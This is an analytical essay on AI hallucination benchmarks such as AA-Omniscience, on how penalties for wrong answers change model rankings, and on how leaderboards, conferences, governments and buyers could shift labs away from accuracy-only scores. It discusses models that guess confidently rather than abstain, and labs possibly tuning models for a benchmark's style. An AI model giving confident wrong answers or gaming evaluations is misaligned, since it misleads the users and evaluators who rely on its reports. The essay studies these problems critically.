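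Some newer tests treat false statements more strictly without subtracting points for them. Artificial Analysis and Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, built a test of 120 legal tasks in which a document with one material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This rewards checking citations. But a refusal to write the document also scores zero, and guessing can't score lower than that, so the test has a stricter definition of a right answer but keeps accuracy-only scoring.

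### Has publishing the rates changed the models?

AA-Omniscience has been public for a year, long enough to look for an effect. When it launched, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Gemini 3 Pro soon joined those three, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that its net score of 13 was the best of 40 models. Gemini 4 Carbon has since scored 54 on a version without the easiest questions, which is a very large improvement.

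The firm's hallucination rates show that the labs took different approaches. Gemini 3 Pro's rate in the table is an estimate. Artificial Analysis later put the model's accuracy at 56%. An accuracy in the mid-50s with a net score of 13 implies about 40 wrong answers per hundred questions. The figure for GPT-5.4 comes from the news site Aigazine.

| Company | Late 2025 | First half of 2026 | Fall 2026 |
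|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: roughly 90% | – | Gemini 4 Carbon (high): 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 (high): 51% | GPT-5.4: about 89% | GPT-6.2 Astra (max): 59% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5: 58% | – | Claude Opus 5.5 (max): 50% |
| xAI | – | Grok 4.20: 17% | – |

Google's wrong answers fell from about 40 per hundred questions with Gemini 3 Pro to 5 with Gemini 4 Carbon, while accuracy rose by only a few points. Almost all of the gain in net score came from guessing less. OpenAI's wrong-answer rate rose sharply in the months after the test appeared and is still above where it started. Anthropic's fell slightly. If publishing the test had been enough to make labs reduce guessing, OpenAI's models should have improved too.

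Some labs had also trained models to abstain before the test existed. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking-mini often abstained on SimpleQA. Anthropic and OpenAI had another reason, perhaps complaints from business customers, and Google may later have had the same one.

The rates are not perfectly comparable, because each model's rate is based on the questions that model missed. As models learn more, the questions they still miss become more obscure, which may make it easier or harder for them to recognize that they don't know the answers. The effort settings also differ, with Google's models tested at high effort and the others at maximum. More effort does not necessarily raise scores, since GPT-6 Astra scored 44 at high effort and 43 at the next setting up. Neither difference could plausibly explain a fall from roughly 90% to 11%.

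Artificial Analysis has released some of its questions and kept the rest private, and labs probably haven't raised their scores much by training models on the public ones. Across 86 models, the public and private scores had a correlation of 0.991, and the public scores were on average 0.2 points lower. Models that had memorized public answers would have scored higher on those questions.

A lab could still have taught a model to be cautious about this style of question without having it memorize any answers. To check, researchers could look for the same caution on other tests and in ordinary conversations, where nobody publishes a ranking. They could also measure how confident a model has to be before it answers, as researchers did for Gemma 3 27B. A model tuned for the net score should start answering at about 50% confidence. A much higher threshold would suggest that its developer wanted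 more caution than the leaderboard rewards. The most direct evidence would be internal lab documents that cite the score as a reason for training decisions, but none of the companies has published any.

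## What could make AI labs change the headline score

Artificial Analysis has published hallucination rates for a year, and AI labs have responded in very different ways. There are two competing explanations for why most still use accuracy as their headline score. Labs may be stuck in a coordination failure, which a few benchmark and leaderboard operators could end, or they may prefer accuracy because their customers want answers, in which case a new scoring rule would change little.

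### Coordination failure or commercial choice

In OpenAI's blog post, Kalai and colleagues argue that "fixing scoreboards" would help spread methods that already reduce hallucinations. McKay, in *AI Hallucinations Are a Test-Taking Problem, Says OpenAI*, took this to mean that the whole industry would have to coordinate so that every major benchmark adopts new scoring.

Relatively few people may be needed to change the headline score, because some leaderboards share benchmarks. Two of the four leaderboards that Kalai and colleagues examined were built from existing benchmarks. HELM Capabilities used five and the Open LLM Leaderboard used six, and three appeared in both: MMLU-Pro, GPQA and IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions. Changing how a few popular benchmarks are scored would therefore affect several rankings at once.

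A lab can publish a second score alongside the headline one without other labs' agreement, so difficulty coordinating cannot fully explain why labs keep a flawed headline score. OpenAI left the AA-Omniscience net score out of its GPT-6 Astra launch post even though the model had the highest score. Machine translation researchers likewise seldom reported chrF alongside BLEU.

In *Why OpenAI's Solution to AI Hallucinations Would Kill ChatGPT Tomorrow*, published in The Conversation in September 2025, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued that users would soon abandon ChatGPT if it said "I don't know" to even 30% of queries. Estimating confidence also takes extra computation, which is expensive for a service with millions of users. Xing thought the expense worthwhile in fields such as medicine and chip design, where mistakes cost more.

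The 30% figure is probably too high. Xing drew it from the preprint's analysis of rare facts in training data, but most requests to a chatbot don't concern rare facts. If one request in ten were for an obscure fact and the model abstained on a third of those, it would abstain on about 3% of all requests. The amount of computation depends on the method. The consistency check in the *Nature* experiment at least doubles it, since the model has to answer twice and compare the answers. But GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of SimpleQA questions without that kind of check.

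There is little direct evidence on what users prefer. Xing mentions an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, where people engaged less with displays that flagged uncertain readings. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024) provides a better test. Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included first-person expressions of doubt, people had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often, but they got more of the questions right. This supports Xing's worry about trust, but it also suggests that expressions of doubt help users. The experiment did not test whether people would switch to a more confident product.

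Whether a lab gains by guessing depends partly on how often users catch mistakes. Suppose a lab gains 1 unit of goodwill whenever its model answers and loses 5 whenever a user discovers that an answer was wrong. If the model is right with probability p and users discover a share d of its mistakes, the lab's expected gain from answering is:

1 − 5d(1 − p)

If users catch only one mistake in ten, the lab can expect to gain from an answer even when the model is certain to be wrong. If they catch half, the lab gains only when the model is more than 60% sure. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a lab could profit from guesses that harm its users. This suggests that pressure for abstention will come first from customers who check answers, such as law firms and hospitals.

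Some labs have already accepted models that abstain more often, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google with Gemini 4 Carbon. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they lost any users as a result. Labs could find out by giving randomly chosen users a more cautious version of a model, but they seldom publish such tests.

### Old results can be rescored, with limits

A new headline metric is easier to adopt if people can still compare new models with old ones. For a test whose grader recorded right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, this takes one line of arithmetic:

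score = share right − L × share wrong

Anyone who knows those shares can calculate the score for any penalty L without seeing a single answer.

Translation researchers had no such shortcut. Rescoring an old system with COMET requires its translations, which few authors released.

Rescoring fails, however, if the model never abstained. Its share of wrong answers is then simply 1 minus its accuracy, a, and the formula becomes:

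a − L(1 − a) = (1 + L)a − L

If models never abstain, a score that subtracts a penalty for wrong answers always rises with accuracy, so no penalty can change the ranking. With a penalty of 3 per wrong answer, for example, models with accuracies of 80% and 75% score 0.20 and 0, which keeps them in the same order. Multiple-choice tests such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro offer no "I don't know" option, so their old results contain few abstentions or none. To get results with more abstentions, someone has to run the models again and tell them they may abstain.

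Even when a model did abstain, its old answers reflect the instructions it had then. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that errors carried no penalty, its abstention rate fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Their experiment with four leading models shows how much instructions can matter. Both columns use a penalty of 1, without the consistency check.

| Model | Ordinary answers, rescored | New answers, with the scoring stated |
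|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

Gemini 3 Pro leads either way, but the order of the other three reverses. The gaps between them are small, so their exact order is uncertain. Still, a leaderboard that mixed rescored old models with newly tested ones would disadvantage the old ones. Old translations can be rescored without this problem, because the metric applied later doesn't affect what the system produced.

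Rerunning models on short questions is cheap. The whole *Nature* experiment cost $2,778.56. Each of the four models answered 4,326 questions twice under five sets of instructions, which makes about 173,000 answers at 1.6 cents each, including the consistency checks. At that rate, one pass through SimpleQA costs about $70 per model. Long coding tasks cost far more, and outsiders can't rerun a model that its developer has withdrawn.

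Humanity's Last Exam offers a way around this because it requires a confidence level with every answer, so an evaluator can treat any answer below the confidence threshold as an abstention. At a penalty of 3, for instance, an answer with 60% confidence would count as "I don't know". This works only if the models' stated confidence is reasonably accurate, and in mid-2025 most models tested on it had calibration errors above 70%.

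Anyone who wants to use these methods in a few years will need records that evaluators save now. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the AI institutes of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to keep full logs of the model's responses and the grader's judgments. With those logs, someone could separate abstentions from mistakes even if the original grader had marked both as incorrect.

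### Leaderboards and benchmarks

Since the transition is affordable, the harder problem is who would start it. Each possible route depends on different people.

| Route | Who must act | What they could gain | What they risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a leaderboard's default ranking | Its operator | A more useful ranking | Labs and readers may prefer a rival leaderboard |
| Issue a benchmark with penalties | Its maintainers | New use for an old test | A break with earlier scores |
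| Report both scores | A single lab | Credit for caution | An unflattering second number |
| Change conference rules | Program chairs and reviewers | Papers that are easier to judge | Extra work for authors |
| Make a joint commitment | Competing labs | No disadvantage from going first | A penalty that suits a rival |
| Demand error and abstention rates | Buyers, evaluators or governments | Fewer costly mistakes | Fewer willing suppliers |

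A leaderboard operator can act fastest, but its decision may not change which scores labs announce. WMT's organizers dropped BLEU from nearly all their own rankings, but most authors kept reporting it in their papers. Artificial Analysis has a similar problem with AA-Omniscience, because labs and news outlets more often quote its Intelligence Index.

The operator of a popular index could give more weight to a test that penalizes wrong answers. Suppose this test makes up a share w of the index and deducts L points for each wrong answer, the rest of the index uses accuracy-only scoring, and a model behaves the same way on every test. A guess with probability p of being right then changes the index by p − wL(1 − p) on average, so the index works like a single test with a penalty of w × L. If one of nine equal parts has a penalty of 1, guessing still raises the index on average whenever the model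 is more than 10% sure. To raise that threshold to 50%, the operator would need a penalty of 9 on that one test, or a penalty of 1 on all nine.

Operators can also choose different tests. HELM includes hundreds of evaluations, and some give credit for "I don't know". One of these measures social bias with questions such as who probably planted a bomb when a Christian and a Muslim are both fleeing the explosion. Stanford put it on a separate safety leaderboard. When choosing tests for HELM Capabilities, the team considered how recent, well made and widely adopted each one was, and whether the best models had already mastered it. The team could easily have also considered whether each test gives credit for abstaining.

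Benchmark maintainers can influence labs more directly, because labs quote benchmarks by name. Adding an open rubric takes one line per question, but penalizing wrong answers makes mistakes in the answer key more harmful. If the key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer loses the point it deserved plus the penalty. With a penalty of 3, it loses four points on that question instead of one.

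There is some evidence of this problem. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on tests of 14 leading models working as agents, meaning they carried out tasks on their own. In a customer-service benchmark, some agents looked overconfident because their correct solutions were wrongly graded as failures. After the researchers removed the faulty tasks, nearly every agent's score for predicting its own success improved.

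Lenient grading has the opposite effect. Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as graders sometimes accept long answers that are wrong. If a grader accepts one wrong answer in five, a penalty of 3 sets the confidence threshold at about 69% instead of 75%. This is because an answer that is right with probability p gets full marks with probability p + 0.2(1 − p), which reaches 75% when p is about 69%. Maintainers would need to check their questions and graders before imposing heavy penalties.

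The history of machine translation is fairly encouraging evidence that researchers will adopt new versions of tests. Translation researchers accepted new WMT test sets every year while keeping BLEU, and AI labs also replace tests readily. OpenAI's length penalty on HealthBench Professional shows that a benchmark with a built-in deduction can appear in a launch table. But OpenAI wrote that benchmark itself, and in its launch table it still reported only accuracy for Humanity's Last Exam, which outsiders maintain.

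### Reporting both scores

A lab that wanted to go first could publish both accuracy and a penalized score. It could still compare its results with those of older models, and the extra runs would cost little. Most translation researchers who adopted COMET also reported it alongside the older metric, BLEU.

Being the first lab to change the headline score can seem like a disadvantage because a cautious model scores lower on accuracy. A lab can avoid most of this loss by adding an instruction to its accuracy tests for the model to make its best guess, which is what put GPT-5-mini ahead of o4-mini. The lab can then rerun the test with a stated penalty for wrong answers to show how reliably the model abstains when it should.

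Official guidance leaves room for this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to score every model the same way but lets them adapt prompts when the aim is to find out what a model can do. The main obstacle is that independent leaderboards choose their own prompts, so a cautious model would still look worse there unless the operator told every model to guess.

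Reporting both scores does not guarantee that anyone will switch. COMET gave translation researchers a better second number, but nearly every paper still reported BLEU through 2023. SimpleQA reported right answers, wrong answers and abstentions from the start, but DeepSeek quoted only the first. Anthropic's net score for Claude Opus 4.6 is the best recent example of a lab publishing a penalized score, but it appeared in a long technical report. A lab could commit more strongly by putting the penalized score first and announcing the date it would stop leading with accuracy.

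### Conference rules

Academic conferences can require disclosures that labs otherwise make only voluntarily. NeurIPS, for example, has made authors complete a checklist since 2021. The 2025 version included questions about statistical significance and limitations, but none about how often a model answered wrongly or abstained.

Adding that question would be easy and could help researchers who work on hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues point out that researchers usually judge their methods by accuracy or pass rates. The consistency check cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by ten points, so a useful method would look like a failure in a paper that reported only accuracy. If every paper had to report mistakes and abstentions separately, reviewers could see what the method had achieved.

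Reviewers did influence translation papers, but in the known examples they mostly favored the old metric, BLEU. Marie and colleagues proposed a four-point score that would have rewarded better practice, and ACL gave their paper an award. Nearly every translation paper at ACL conferences in the next two years still reported BLEU. Recommendations seem to have little effect when there is no penalty for ignoring them.

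Even a strict conference rule would not apply to the scores that matter most, the ones in labs' model announcements, because labs don't need reviewers' approval to publish them. Conferences could influence those scores only indirectly, by making penalized scores familiar to the researchers labs hire.

### Who chooses the penalty

A joint commitment would remove the disadvantage of going first, since every lab would change its headline metric on the same day. There is no public sign of one so far. The labs would also have to agree on a penalty, and each would have a reason to prefer a different one. Using the rounded AA-Omniscience results for three leading models, the scores per hundred questions would be:

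| Penalty L | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 65 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 56.5 | 56.5 | 57 |
| 1 | 54 | 48 | 46 |
| 3 | 44 | 14 | 2 |

Judging by these results alone, Google should want a penalty above about half a point and Anthropic one below it. Labs don't always choose the rule that favors them, since Anthropic had already used a penalty of 1 for its net score. But it made that choice before these results, and a company might be less willing to help a competitor once it knew which rule would put that competitor first.

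Principles the labs already accept don't determine how large the penalty for a wrong answer should be. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for how its models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Any penalty greater than zero fits that order. Kalai and colleagues call the ranking vague and warn that if a score doesn't reflect how much harm mistakes really do, an overconfident or overly timid model can beat one that abstains at the right times. They consider a penalty of 1 arguably better than none but not suitable for every use.

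Averaging over several penalties sounds neutral, but labs could argue about that too. For any single penalty, deducting L points for a mistake ranks models in the same order as giving t points for an abstention. Once someone averages over several penalties, the two methods can disagree. Kalai and colleagues tested penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, which correspond to abstention rewards of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. Suppose two models give the same answers at every penalty:

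| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Average with penalties | Average with abstention rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 20 | −5.0 | 70.8 |
| B | 45 | 10 | 45 | 12.5 | 69.2 |

Model B scores higher with penalties because the deduction of 9 dominates the average, while Model A scores higher with abstention rewards, which can never exceed 1. A lab that knew its results could make a reasonable case for either method.

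Standards committees regularly deal with this kind of dispute. In Farrell and Saloner's model, negotiation is more likely to produce a common standard than waiting for one party to lead, but it takes longer. ECMWF's member states, which cooperate more than they compete, have such a committee for weather scores. AI labs would probably need a neutral host, such as a standards agency. They could also follow whoever moved first, as translation researchers followed DARPA. A penalty of 1 is the obvious candidate because Artificial Analysis and Anthropic have both used it.

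### What official guidance asks for

Governments could require labs to report error and abstention rates without waiting for them to agree. The main official guidance from 2025 and 2026 does not appear to require this.

In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft called AI 800-2 for comment until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary guidance, mainly for technical staff who test AI systems, and also invites comments from procurement specialists. According to a comment from Princeton researchers, the draft suggests reporting results for individual questions and treats the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice. Both would help others rescore a test. But the researchers found nothing in the draft about asking models for their confidence, and they recommended adding calibration and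 proper scoring rules, a family that includes Brier's score. They had found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability, which includes how well a model predicts its own failures, barely improved.

NIST has also worked on measuring accuracy more precisely. In AI 800-3, also published in 2026, it tested 22 models on three popular benchmarks and used a statistical model to estimate accuracy, its uncertainty and the difficulty of each question. Like SacreBLEU for BLEU, this makes the familiar number more trustworthy, and perhaps easier to keep, without changing what it rewards.

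The international guidance published in July 2026, which builds on AI 800-2, describes average accuracy as useful for headline comparisons but insufficient on its own, and recommends choosing a metric that fits the purpose of the test. It does not recommend reporting wrong answers and abstentions separately. It defines refusals as responses blocked by safeguards, which leaves no category for a model that declines to answer because it is uncertain. It also suggests that evaluators who want to measure the upper limit of a model's ability may need to adjust prompts to reduce refusals. This is sensible for finding dangerous capabilities, but on a factual test it would erase the difference between a model that abstains when uncertain and one that guesses.

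According to the Georgetown research center CSET, companies that sign the European Union's code for general-purpose models must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists a tendency to "hallucinate" and a lack of reliability only as possible sources of such risks, and attaches no error or abstention rate to them. Signatories must keep detailed results of the evaluations they carry out under the code and give them to the EU's AI Office on request. The office might therefore obtain some error or abstention rates, but the public would not necessarily see them.

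Outside assessors may see results that labs don't publish, so their agreements with labs could fill the gap. There is no public evidence that any of these agreements requires labs to report error and abstention rates.

### What buyers could demand

Government purchasing may influence labs more than guidance does. NIST has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, to support AI evaluation during procurement. DARPA's early backing of BLEU is a precedent from machine translation, though the slow human-assisted form of TER, which the agency chose later, did not spread. A government buyer would have the best chance of influencing the labs if it asked for something easy to report, such as the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on tests that labs already run.

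Buyers could instead set their own penalties for wrong answers. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft method, released in August, that helps organizations build their own evaluations rather than rely on general tests. A hospital could then choose a heavy penalty and a marketing agency a light one. This would suit each buyer better than a shared penalty, but it would not give labs a score to put at the top of a launch post.

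The three shares would be useful to both kinds of buyer, and nobody would have to agree on a penalty first. Suppose a company saves $4 when a model answers a customer's question correctly, loses $20 when it answers wrongly, and neither gains nor loses when it abstains. If its questions were as hard as those in AA-Omniscience, the results above imply these totals per hundred questions:

| Model | Savings from right answers | Losses from wrong answers | Total |
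|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $236 | $100 | +$136 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $272 | $440 | −$168 |

A buyer who saw only accuracy would choose Claude Fable 5.1. If a mistake cost $1 instead of $20, that would be the right choice, with a total of $250 compared with $231 for Gemini 4 Carbon.
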